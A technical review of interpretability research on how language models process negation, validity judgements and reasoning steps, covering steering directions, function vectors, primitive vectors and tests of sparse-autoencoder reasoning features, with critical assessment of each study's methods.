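Take the questions "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The researcher records the residual stream at the same layer and the same token in both runs, and subtracts the plain activation from the negated one. This difference contains whatever "not" changed, including effects peculiar to Spain. Averaging over many pairs keeps what the differences share and lets most of the rest cancel:

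d = average of (h_negated − h_plain)

where h is the activation. To remove negation, the researcher replaces h with h − βd during the run on the negated question. With β = 1, this takes away the average amount that "not" puts in. Adding βd to the activations for a plain prompt does the reverse.

The choice of pairs determines what d contains. Suppose a model has separate directions for the operand P, the operation signal and the result. Inserting "not" changes the signal from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the value of P. The result changes from 1 to 0 if P is true and from 0 to 1 if P is false. In a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the changes in the result cancel, so d is the operation signal. In a set of only true statements, d also contains a component towards "false". Open questions can cause a similar mixture. If a model answers most negated questions about capitals with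 "Paris", d will probably contain a component towards "Paris", at least in later layers.

### Removing negation from questions

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing question sets covering facts, reasoning and images. They negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They first tested eight models. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?". Large commercial models also did this, at rates of about 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer changed, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87 to 98 per cent of cases.

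Models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question when they were more confident of it. Repetition also depended on the answer a model usually gives to negated questions of that type, which helps only if it is wrong for the plain question. Gemma 3-12B, a Google model, changed its answer in 53 per cent of cases where this usual answer differed from its original one, and in 34 per cent where the two were the same.

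To study how negation works when it succeeds, Yoon and colleagues took 1,540 pairs on which Gemma 3-12B had produced a suitable alternative. They swapped what one group of tokens receives from another through attention, and measured how far each swap shifted the gap between the log-probabilities of the alternative and the original answer. A shift of 100 per cent would return the gap to its value for the question without "not". They found that "not" affects the last token of the prompt mostly indirectly. In layers 8 to 11, words such as "the capital of" receive information from "not", and in layers 22 to 25 the last token receives information from those words. Swaps at these two steps shifted the gap by 15 and 22 per cent respectively, compared with 1.3 per cent for swapping what the last token receives directly from "not".

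Negation causes a similar change at the last token from one question to the next. At layer 22, the individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean has about 73 per cent of its squared length along the mean's direction.

This figure may exaggerate the similarity. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that one coordinate of Gemma 3-12B's activations accounted for 84 to 93 per cent of the squared length of their negation directions. Directions from different languages had an average cosine of 0.965 with that coordinate included and 0.673 without it, yet setting it to zero hardly changed the directions' effect on the output. They measured at a different layer and token, so the distortion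 may not be the same size here, but the procedure Yoon and colleagues describe doesn't correct for it.

A more direct test of the direction is to subtract it. Yoon and colleagues did so at the last token only, and Gemma 3-12B returned to its original answer in at most 48.6 per cent of cases. Results at fixed layers were weaker in other model families:

| Model | Layer | Original answer, no intervention | Original answer, direction removed |
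|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

In Llama, the gap shifted most at layer 13 rather than layer 24. Removing the direction at layer 14, and continuing to remove it while Llama wrote its answer, shifted the gap by 21 per cent on two sets of factual questions. The direction therefore has some effect in all four models, but removing it does not reliably undo negation in any of them. One likely reason is that the other tokens still carry information about "not", which later attention heads can read.

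### The heads and neurons that act on the signal

If d is an operation signal, some later components must respond to it. Yoon and colleagues looked for attention heads whose attention changed most under negation, and for neurons whose change in activation should, by a gradient-based estimate, favour the alternative answer. They kept five heads and 256 of the 353,280 neurons in the later layers of Gemma 3-12B. Resetting the heads to their values from the plain question shifted the gap by 21.4 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for random heads in the same layers. Resetting the neurons shifted it by 24.7 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for random neurons. Resetting both sets together shifted it by 35.2 per cent.

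In a second experiment, the researchers removed the direction at layer 24 and then set the chosen heads and neurons to the values they would have had in an ordinary negated run. On 612 pairs, setting these values reduced how often the original answer came back, from 56.6 to 17.4 per cent. With random components, the rate was 39 points higher than with the chosen ones. Much of the direction's effect on the answer therefore passes through the chosen components. The other three models showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

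To find out what each component contributes, Yoon and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the matrix that produces the model's logits to an intermediate vector, such as the output of one head, after the usual rescaling. This gives a list of the tokens whose scores the vector would raise or lower most if it went straight to the output. The list leaves out indirect effects. A vector that matters because a later layer uses it can produce a meaningless list, and a later layer can cancel a vector whose list looks meaningful.

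Based on this evidence, the researchers describe three changes under negation. Some heads attend less to the word that identifies the answer, such as "Spain", and so contribute less support for "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. The neurons then raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris.

The evidence for the three is uneven. Head 13 in layer 31 cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36 to 9 per cent when the answer changed, but restoring what it took from those words shifted the gap by just 0.8 per cent. Doubling the neurons' change under negation lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06, so the alternative gained only relative to the original. Together, the 256 neurons mostly suppress the original answer, though some promote particular replacements. The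 top neurons also vary with the type of question, so these 256 are not a fixed set of "not" neurons. When the researchers chose the top 256 separately for each type, on average only 21.5 per cent of them were in the overall top 256.

These components also perform a looser operation than logical negation. To answer correctly every time, a model would have to take the original answer as an input and exclude it. But the neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, so the procedure is closer to weakening the usual answer and promoting a default alternative of the same kind. The researchers found subspaces that fit this description using distributed alignment search, which learns what part of an activation to swap between runs. Negation mostly left the answer's category unchanged and shifted the ranking within each category in a common direction.

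When the model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. In these failures, head 13's attention to the identifying words fell from 38 to 17 per cent. On 606 repeated answers, doubling the neurons' change reduced the repetition rate from 100 to 58.6 per cent, while removing what five suppressing heads took from the identifying words reduced it only to 94.9 per cent. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is too weak when the original answer has strong support. But when they measured the support coming through these heads on plain questions, it was not larger for the failures in any of the four models, so if their explanation is right, the extra support must come from elsewhere.

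They also trained Gemma 3-12B to enlarge the change that negation already makes to its logits, with a larger increase where the model was more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58 to 97 per cent on new questions from the dataset used for training, and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five datasets.

### Construction and suppression

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, ask how a model combines "not" with the phrase it negates. A typical prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first computes a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of suitable answers such as mammals.

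The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, each with a negated version containing "not" and a plain version with a word such as "indeed" in its place. They tested six models of about seven billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if one suitable word scored higher than one unsuitable word. Accuracy was 92 to 97 per cent on the plain prompts and 45 to 58 per cent on the negated ones. The models were not guessing on the negated prompts, even though their accuracy was close to chance. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, negation moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to make the answer correct.

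By layer 4, a linear classifier could separate negated from plain prompts almost perfectly at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". An attention head only needs to copy information from a nearby word to make this possible. The classifier detects the operation signal, which is present in Llama 3.1-8B even though the model gets only 50.5 per cent of the negated prompts right.

To find which layers matter for negation, Zhou and colleagues used an ablation they call Attention Sink. It lets the last token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful content. Those two tokens already receive 64 to 80 per cent of the attention on average, so the change may disturb the model less than setting a head's output to zero would. Applying it to a few layers around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Around layer 17, accuracy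 rose instead, which suggests that heads there hinder the model's handling of negation. Applying the ablation from layer 17 to the end raised accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. In Mistral-7B, starting from layer 18, it rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent. The researchers picked the best starting layer on the same prompts, so these gains are somewhat inflated.

They checked the middle layers with path patching, a kind of activation patching that restricts the path a change can take through the model. They ran the model on the negated prompt, replaced the attention output of a few layers with its value from the plain prompt, and held attention patterns in other layers fixed. If the model then scored "frog" above "dog", those layers had been supplying the effect of negation. This test pointed to the same middle layers in both models.

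The logit lens suggested what these layers supply. For "not a gas", their attention outputs raised the score of "solid". For "not in Asia" they raised "America", and for "not near the ocean" they raised "inland". To count such cases, the researchers took the ten most promoted tokens from each of nine middle layers and had a language model mark those related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. The model marked at least one in more than 80 per cent of examples. Among the most demoted tokens, it marked words related to Y in more than 30 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

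The two percentages are a poor measure of relative importance. Many more words count as related to "not in Asia" than to "Asia", and nine lists of ten tokens give many chances for one to fit. The marker's instructions, for example, listed "Remaining" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same count on the plain prompts would show how often such words appear without negation. Counting examples also does not measure the size of the effect. A layer that slightly raises "solid" in every example would score 100 per cent, even if its main effect on the answer came from strongly lowering "gas" in some of them.

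The search for individual features had limited success. The researchers used sparse autoencoders for Llama's later MLP layers and examined about 20 examples by hand, with about 50 latents for each. They found latents that promoted suitable answers in eight examples, and only 13 interpretable latents overall. In the other examples, either the latents made no sense or the decisive part of the activation was in what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each interpretable latent stands for a possible answer, so it carries part of the result but nothing specific to negation. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, for example, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

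### Do the two accounts conflict?

Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression and a weak correction, whereas Zhou and colleagues emphasise construction and interference from late heads. Their experiments differ in ways that could produce much of this contrast:

| | Yoon and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "What is not the capital of Spain?" | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" |
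| What to exclude | The model has to recall it | The prompt names it |
| Models studied in detail | Instruction-tuned, 4 to 12 billion parameters | Base models, 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Success | The written answer changes | A suitable word outscores an unsuitable one |
| Main evidence on mechanism | Shifts in log-probability after interventions | Related words in logit-lens lists |

The prompts matter most. "Amphibian" appears next to "not" in the text, so the model can combine the two early and arrive at something like "mammal". In the question about Spain, the excluded item is Madrid, which the model has not yet retrieved when it processes "not", so weakening the retrieval is a natural way to keep Madrid out of the answer. Some of Zhou and colleagues' phrases also have obvious opposites, such as "solid" for "gas", but Madrid has none.

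In both studies, information about "not" first reaches nearby words in the early layers and then reaches the last token around the middle of the network, at about layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layers 22 to 25 of 48 in Gemma 3-12B. This timing suggests why removing the direction at layer 24 did nothing in Llama. The last token had received the information about ten layers earlier, and the model had probably finished much of the computation that depends on it.

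The explanations of failure are also compatible, because the score of an answer is a sum. If negation subtracts 3 points from "Madrid" and everything else adds 5, the model repeats "Madrid". A researcher can prevent this by strengthening the negation or weakening the other contributions. Yoon and colleagues mainly strengthened the negation, Zhou and colleagues mainly weakened the other contributions, and each fixed only some of the errors. It is still unclear how far the replacement depends on the excluded item. Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that it does, since "not a gas" and "not in Asia" promote quite different words. But the neurons in Gemma mostly promote the same candidates within a category. Applying both sets of measurements to one set of prompts, some with the excluded item in the text and some without, would show whether the prompts explain the difference.

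### Other languages and other wordings

Nguyen and colleagues tested negation directions in translation with six models and four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese). For each language, they made directions from 150 pairs of short sentences, recording activations at the verb or adjective that "not" applies to. They added or subtracted a multiple of the direction at every token of a new sentence while the model translated it. They counted a flip only if the translation gained or lost a negation, stayed in the right language, was not garbled and kept the rest of its content.

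Within a language, adding the direction inserted a negation in 60 to 99 per cent of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 75 to 100 per cent. Random vectors of the same length never inserted a negation and removed one in at most 8 per cent of cases. A direction made from English alone inserted negations in 48 to 100 per cent of cases across the four languages and removed them in 77 to 99 per cent. In the three models tested further, it also worked at least 85 per cent of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to make it.

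These rates are far above the 48.6 per cent that Yoon and colleagues reached, but the interventions and tasks are different. Nguyen and colleagues usually added two or four times the average difference at every token of the sentence, whereas Yoon and colleagues' main figure comes from subtracting the average difference once, at one token. Translation is also an easier task, because a model has to detect "not" and write the corresponding word, but need not work out what follows from the negation, recall a fact or find an alternative.

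The direction represents more than one particular word. Models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence using an English word with the opposite meaning, such as "unwilling". In 30 of 44 such cases, subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning. For example, "We are unwilling to participate" became "We want to participate", and "rarely" became "often".

In three models with available sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a single SAE latent could also add or remove negation. One in layer 4 of Gemma 3-4B responds mainly to negation words, such as "not", the French "pas" and the Vietnamese "không". Adding or subtracting its direction flipped at least 91 per cent of translations in each of the four languages. A latent in Qwen3.5-9B did at least as well, but the one in Llama 3.1-8B removed only 57 per cent of negations from Vietnamese. The Gemma latent is a very clear example of an operation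 signal, because it detects the negation word and changing it makes the model proceed as if the word were present or absent.

These experiments cover only half the cases needed to decide whether the direction behaves like a complete negation. The researchers added it to plain sentences and subtracted it from negated ones. If the direction is a signal for "not", adding it to a sentence that already contains "not" should leave the sentence negated, but if it reverses the sentence's meaning, adding it should cancel the existing negation.

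Linear probes detected negation perfectly over a wide range of layers, but the directions controlled the translation over a narrower range, mostly the early to middle layers.

Evidence about different wordings within English is thinner. Yoon and colleagues averaged over their four wordings, so their direction reflects what the four have in common. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) compared individual wordings in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, but they tested attention heads, not directions. For each pair of sentences, they took the log-probability of one target word after the plain version and subtracted its log-probability after the negated version. They treated a positive score as a failure to respond to negation.

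The researchers identified a few heads in layers 4 to 6 by copying activations from plain sentences into negated ones. Setting those heads to zero raised the score for all five wordings: "never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" and "can't". In a follow-up they call a rescue, the researchers put values from the plain sentence into the same heads, and the score rose further. This confirms that the heads affect the output, but it can't show that they restore negation, since the inserted values come from a sentence without any. On 360 pairs of natural sentences, removing the heads lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

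The meaning of the score also depends on the target word. If the target is "Paris" after "The capital of France is", then adding "not" should make "Paris" less likely, so a positive score is correct. The study therefore supports the claim that the same heads affect several wordings in similar sentences, but it does not show that GPT-2 has a general circuit for negation.

### A direction called "validity"

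An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether the conclusion is actually true is a different question. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, although its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 arguments of this kind to see whether models keep the two apart. Half had plausible conclusions, meaning ones that are true in the real world, and about 42 per cent were valid. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged their validity with these accuracies:

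| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model does well when logic and plausibility agree and much worse when they conflict. The researchers call the average drop in accuracy from the first case to the second the content effect. Here it is 0.348, where 0 would mean that plausibility makes no difference and 1 that it fully determines the model's answers.

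The validity direction is the average activation at the last token before the verdict when a model answers "valid", minus the average when it answers "invalid". The plausibility direction is calculated the same way, but from a task where the models judge only whether the conclusion is true or false. Both calculations group examples by the model's own verdict, whether or not it is correct. Adding or subtracting either direction in late layers could reverse nearly every verdict on its own task, but doing so in early layers had almost no effect.

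The validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over the layers where steering worked. Two control directions, one for harmless requests and one for whether a term is broader or narrower than another, had cosine similarities with the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, steering with the plausibility direction reversed most judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction reversed most judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

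Bertolazzi and colleagues infer that the models confuse validity with plausibility because their representations of the two are entangled. But part of the overlap may come from how the researchers computed the directions. By the accuracies above, about 70 per cent of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35 per cent of those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages therefore includes some plausibility, even if the model represents the two properties along perpendicular directions. If those directions were equally strong, the resulting cosine would be 0.35/√(1 + 0.35²), or about 0.33. This would also make the cosine larger in models with a stronger content effect, as the researchers observed.

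This cannot be the whole explanation. When the models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, the content effect in Qwen3-14B fell from 0.213 to 0.014, but the two directions stayed about as close as before. That result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own account, because if the overlap between the directions causes the confusion, there should be less overlap when there is less confusion. The researchers acknowledge that they have not explained this.

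A simpler possibility is that both directions largely encode the answer the model is about to give. The activations come from the token just before the model writes "valid" or "true", and steering works in late layers, where the model is close to choosing that word. "Valid" and "true" are both approving answers with similar meanings, so steering towards one could easily make the other more likely. The control tasks rule out a direction shared by every two-way choice, but not one shared by "valid" and "true".

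The researchers reduced the content effect by steering. They subtracted the average activation on the truth task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. This vector marks which task the model is doing and contains no information about which arguments are valid. The result therefore shows that the model can rely less on plausibility, but not that the researchers have isolated a representation of validity.

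"Verdict of validity" would be a safer name for the original direction, because it separates arguments the model will label valid from those it will label invalid, whether or not the labels are correct. To justify the name "validity", researchers would have to group arguments by whether they are in fact valid, with equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions in each group, and then show that the direction controls validity judgements about new forms of argument without affecting judgements of truth.

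## Reasoning steps as directions: injection tests and counterexamples

A researcher can negate a question by adding one word, then compare the model's runs with and without it. This comparison is harder for a step such as "go to the nearest city next", because no single word adds or removes it. The researcher first has to find where the step occurs in a long solution, then build a direction from the activations there. The main method for doing this grew out of work on function vectors, which make a model perform a task it would otherwise have to infer from examples.

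### Function vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model can infer that it should write an antonym. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that carry this inferred task in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token and averaged it over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that GPT-J could no longer infer the task, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

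Adding the vector to the residual stream at layer 9 makes GPT-J perform the task on a single word with no examples. Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and the capitals of countries, average accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only the words the model got right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent without the vector.

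The vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain the answer. It also can't be a fixed step from each word to its opposite. If adding v to the vector for "hot" gave "cold", and adding v again gave "hot", then v would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore combine the vector with the word, which fits the finding that adding it in late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than performing the task itself, which makes it an operation signal.

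A simpler explanation is that the vector just raises the scores of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capitals into token scores, "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" were among the highest. To test this explanation, they built a copy of each vector that matched the original only on its 100 highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2 per cent with the original to 4.8 per cent with the copy, but accuracy on capitals fell only from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent. Much of the accuracy on capitals may therefore come from the vector raising the scores of capital cities in general, while the country in the prompt determines which one the model picks.

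Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, argues that such vectors redirect abilities the model already has. In each of six models, accuracy with the vector correlated across 12 tasks with accuracy without it, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.87. Part of this correlation is expected anyway, since a model that already gets most answers right will usually still do so after a small change to its activations. The layers involved are better evidence that the model computes the answer after the injection. The vectors worked best when Nadaf added them in layers 2 to 8, but the answers became readable with the logit lens only from about layer 28.

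### From written solutions to primitive vectors

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, extended the method to steps inside long solutions, which they call algorithmic primitives. Their main test was the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A common shortcut, the nearest-neighbour rule, is to always go next to the closest unvisited city. It is quick but doesn't always find the shortest route. In their sample problem, with cities numbered 0 to 5, the closest city to 0 is 5, at a distance of 37, and the closest to 5 is 4, at 26. Continuing this way gives the route 0→5→4→1→3→2→0, which has a length of 195.

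The researchers studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training on step-by-step solutions. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran Phi-4 over solutions written by the two models and recorded the residual stream in layer 17, out of 40, at every token.
2. They sorted these activations into 50 clusters with k-means, a method that looks for 50 central points and assigns each activation to the nearest one.
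3. For each cluster they showed GPT-4o 50 tokens, each with the 15 tokens before and after it, and asked for a short phrase describing their role. They also labelled some clusters by hand.
4. They selected 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads by Todd and colleagues' procedure, using the same six word tasks. For each cluster, they averaged these heads' outputs over all its tokens in 100 solutions from each model. The result is the cluster's primitive vector, v.
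5. While Phi-4 wrote a new solution, they replaced the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and counted how often the step appeared in the text.

The researchers selected the 35 heads using tasks such as forming plurals, which don't favour route planning. That makes a success more surprising, but the vectors may omit heads that matter only for routes. The researchers also did not subtract an average over other tokens, as is usual for negation directions. Every primitive vector therefore includes whatever the heads output on route-planning text in general, and this shared part could produce effects unrelated to any particular step.

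Some of the labels are imprecise. GPT-4o described the cluster that the researchers had named "nearest_neighbor" by hand as "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which would fit other strategies too. When a language model grouped the 46 clusters that occurred regularly in Phi-4-Reasoning's routes, eight of them turned out to mark notation or wording rather than a reasoning step.

Lippl and colleagues also clustered activations from three other kinds of problem. 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values of variables that satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a or not b or c". One cluster corresponded to supposing that a clause is true and appeared mostly in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions, while another corresponded to setting a variable to true and appeared mostly in Phi-4's. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one cluster marked checks and changes of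 approach. On a task that asks for the shortest path through a tree of numbered rooms, one cluster marked plans for a breadth-first search, which explores all rooms at one distance before going further.

The researchers did not inject vectors while a model solved any of these three kinds of problem. For 3-SAT, the most explicitly logical of the four, the evidence therefore shows only that certain activations accompany certain text, as in Jeong and colleagues' study of reasoning steps. Some clusters also depend on which model wrote the text. Two separate clusters on AIME were labeled "solve_equation", one found mainly in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions and the other in Phi-4's. A 3-SAT cluster consisted largely of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that Phi-4 uses more often.

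### What injection changed

The researchers tested six vectors from the route problems at six layers and a range of strengths, and reported the largest change in each measure. They also tested all six at one fixed setting, and built copies of them from the 100 highest-scoring tokens, as Todd and colleagues had done.

| Vector | Measure | Best setting | Layer 17, strength 1.25 | Best setting, 100-token copy |
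|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the rule | +56.1% | +0.7% | +21.1% |
| New route | Number of distinct valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first sum of distances | −86.5% | −85.9% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −16.2% |
| Compare or verify | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +2,458.5% |
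| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +71.7% |

All figures are changes relative to Phi-4 without an injection. At the best settings, each measure changed most under a vector with a matching label. This is good evidence that the vectors differ in what they do, because an arbitrary disturbance would not produce such a pattern. The effect sizes are less trustworthy, because picking the largest of many results exaggerates an effect, and the nearest-neighbour effect almost vanished at the fixed setting. Lippl and colleagues say that the nearest-neighbour vector works better in slightly earlier layers. They also say that all the others still produce their effects at the fixed setting, but none of the six vectors increased the number of verification words there.

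Another control tested whether the vectors merely promote certain words. The researchers added them at the end of the residual stream, where no later layer could process them. Adding the nearest-neighbour vector there produced about 23 points of the 56-point increase. The copy made from 100 tokens produced an increase of 21 points. Promoting words therefore explains perhaps two-fifths of this effect, and the rest depends on later layers. The copy of the first verification vector produced more comparison words than the original did, so the tokens the vector promotes are enough to explain that result.

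Strong injections also disrupted the rest of the solution. When the researchers chose the layer and strength that most increased verification or comparison words, the number of distinct routes fell by more than 95 per cent. Phi-4 may have been checking routes that the researchers had already placed in its answer, but counting words such as "check" cannot establish whether it checked anything. The nearest-neighbour vector was much less disruptive. At its best setting, the share of routes following the rule rose by 56 per cent, while the number of routes fell by only 4 per cent. The final-answer vector brought forward a correctly formatted answer with a valid route, not just the tag that introduces one. The researchers did not report whether any of the injections led to shorter routes.

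### Subtracting, adding and transferring vectors

Subtracting the "compute distance" vector made Phi-4 less likely to add up distances, while injecting it had the opposite effect. To test addition, Lippl and colleagues used small graph tasks with a one-letter answer. One task is to name the last node of a path, and another is to name the node with the larger reward. A combined task is to name the node with the largest reward among those that end a path. In one example, the paths are B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, and the prompt lists rewards for A (65), V (15) and Y (75 in one list and 45 in another). Y is on neither path, so the answer is A.

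In Llama-3-8B, adding the "last node" and "larger reward" vectors let the model do the combined task without examples nearly as well as it did with them. The researchers tried the same addition in Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and three Qwen models, and it worked in only some of them. They suggest that models implement composition differently.

Even when adding the two vectors works, the model may not be composing two operations. Suppose one vector raises the scores of A and V because they end a path, and the other raises scores in proportion to reward. The sum would favour A, the only candidate that both ends a path and has a high reward, even though neither operation used the other's result.

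Todd and colleagues tested vector addition on tasks where one operation needs the other's result. In one task, GPT-J had to give the capital of the last country in a list. They built a vector for this by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item". With this vector, GPT-J reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent when given ten examples and 15 per cent with a function vector taken directly from the task. The same method failed for translating the last item into French, with 6 per cent accuracy compared with 45 per cent when given examples. Vector arithmetic can therefore sometimes combine choosing an item with transforming it, but it doesn't work for all combinations of operations.

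The clearest evidence of transfer between tasks comes from vectors for naming the first or last node of a path. Lippl and colleagues extracted them from short questions and injected them into Phi-4 partway through a travelling-salesperson solution, just after the model had written a route. The "first node" vector made Phi-4 mention the first city more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the "last node" vector did not (p = 0.74). The pattern was reversed for the last city. A general disturbance would not explain this difference between the vectors.

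Vectors from AIME problems had less specific effects. The researchers injected four of them, labelled "solve_equation", "verification", "plan_final_answer" and "spatial_reasoning", into Phi-4 as it worked on route problems. All four increased both the number of distinct routes and the share that followed the nearest-neighbour rule. Solving an equation has no obvious connection to nearest-neighbour routes. Writing many routes and using this rule are both typical of Phi-4-Reasoning, so the vectors may share a component that pushes Phi-4 towards that model's style.

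### Performing a step or calling for it

The vector cannot work out which city is nearest, even if it increases nearest-neighbour routes, because it is the same for every problem and the nearest city depends on the distances in the prompt. To go from city 0 to city 5 in the sample problem, Phi-4 has to look up five distances and find that 37 is the smallest. Later layers must do this, and the vector can at most signal that this step comes next. The negation signal is similar, since later layers have to combine it with whatever the sentence negates.

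The injection experiments do not identify the attention heads that look up the distances or the neurons that compare them. A route counts as nearest-neighbour if it matches the rule, however the model arrived at it. Adding the vector may also trigger the step even if something else normally triggers it. Phi-4-Reasoning usually starts a solution with a nearest-neighbour route, so researchers could test this by subtracting the vector at that point and checking whether the model stops following the rule.

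By contrast, *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a program outside the language model applies user-written logical rules to the model's SAE latents. The system's deductions are therefore not evidence of logical operations in the model's own weights.

### Trying to falsify "reasoning features"

Several research groups have looked for reasoning among SAE latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. They pick the latents whose activation differs most and call them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, object that the two kinds of text also differ in wording. A latent that responds only to the word "wait" would distinguish the two kinds of text well. Steering with it could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer,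 even though the latent encoded nothing about reconsidering.

They propose three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text.
- It does not respond to other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It responds in the same way when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing its logic.

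To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each of two collections of worked solutions, one mathematical and one on general questions, and 1,000 passages of web text. They scored each passage by a latent's highest activation on any token, ranked the latents by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combined the two collections with seven layers from three models, two of them versions of Google's Gemma 3. The other eight used three further models or different ways of ranking the latents.

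For the injection test, the researchers found the words that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into web text, for example by putting three at the start. In the 14 main configurations, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of candidates, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. Only 23 to 66 per cent showed a large effect, which they define as a d of at least 0.8. The share was lower still in two Gemma 2 models, at no more than 8 per cent.

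Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting words and classified each latent by its strongest result, which inflates these percentages somewhat. They compared the altered passages only with the originals, not with passages containing random extra words, so some of the increase could come from inserting anything at all. Still, the large effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that the latents detect reasoning itself. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' average activation rose from 417 on web text to 550 after the insertions, close to the 558 they reached on real solutions. The medians were further apart, at 69 after insertion and 144 on real solutions.

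### Paraphrases, counterexamples and steering

The latents that did not respond to inserted words got a harder test. For each one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the passages that activated it most, proposed a description of the pattern it detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent to more than half its highest level on the worked solutions. The second was a paraphrase of a solution that should keep the latent below 5 per cent of that level. Gemini could make up to ten attempts, writing five texts of each kind per attempt.

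None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations passed. One latent responded to first-person accounts with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It was active on the sentence "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply", but not on a plain calculation of how many stickers remain when someone with seven gives away four. Gemini had produced that calculation by rewriting a passage that began by announcing a plan.

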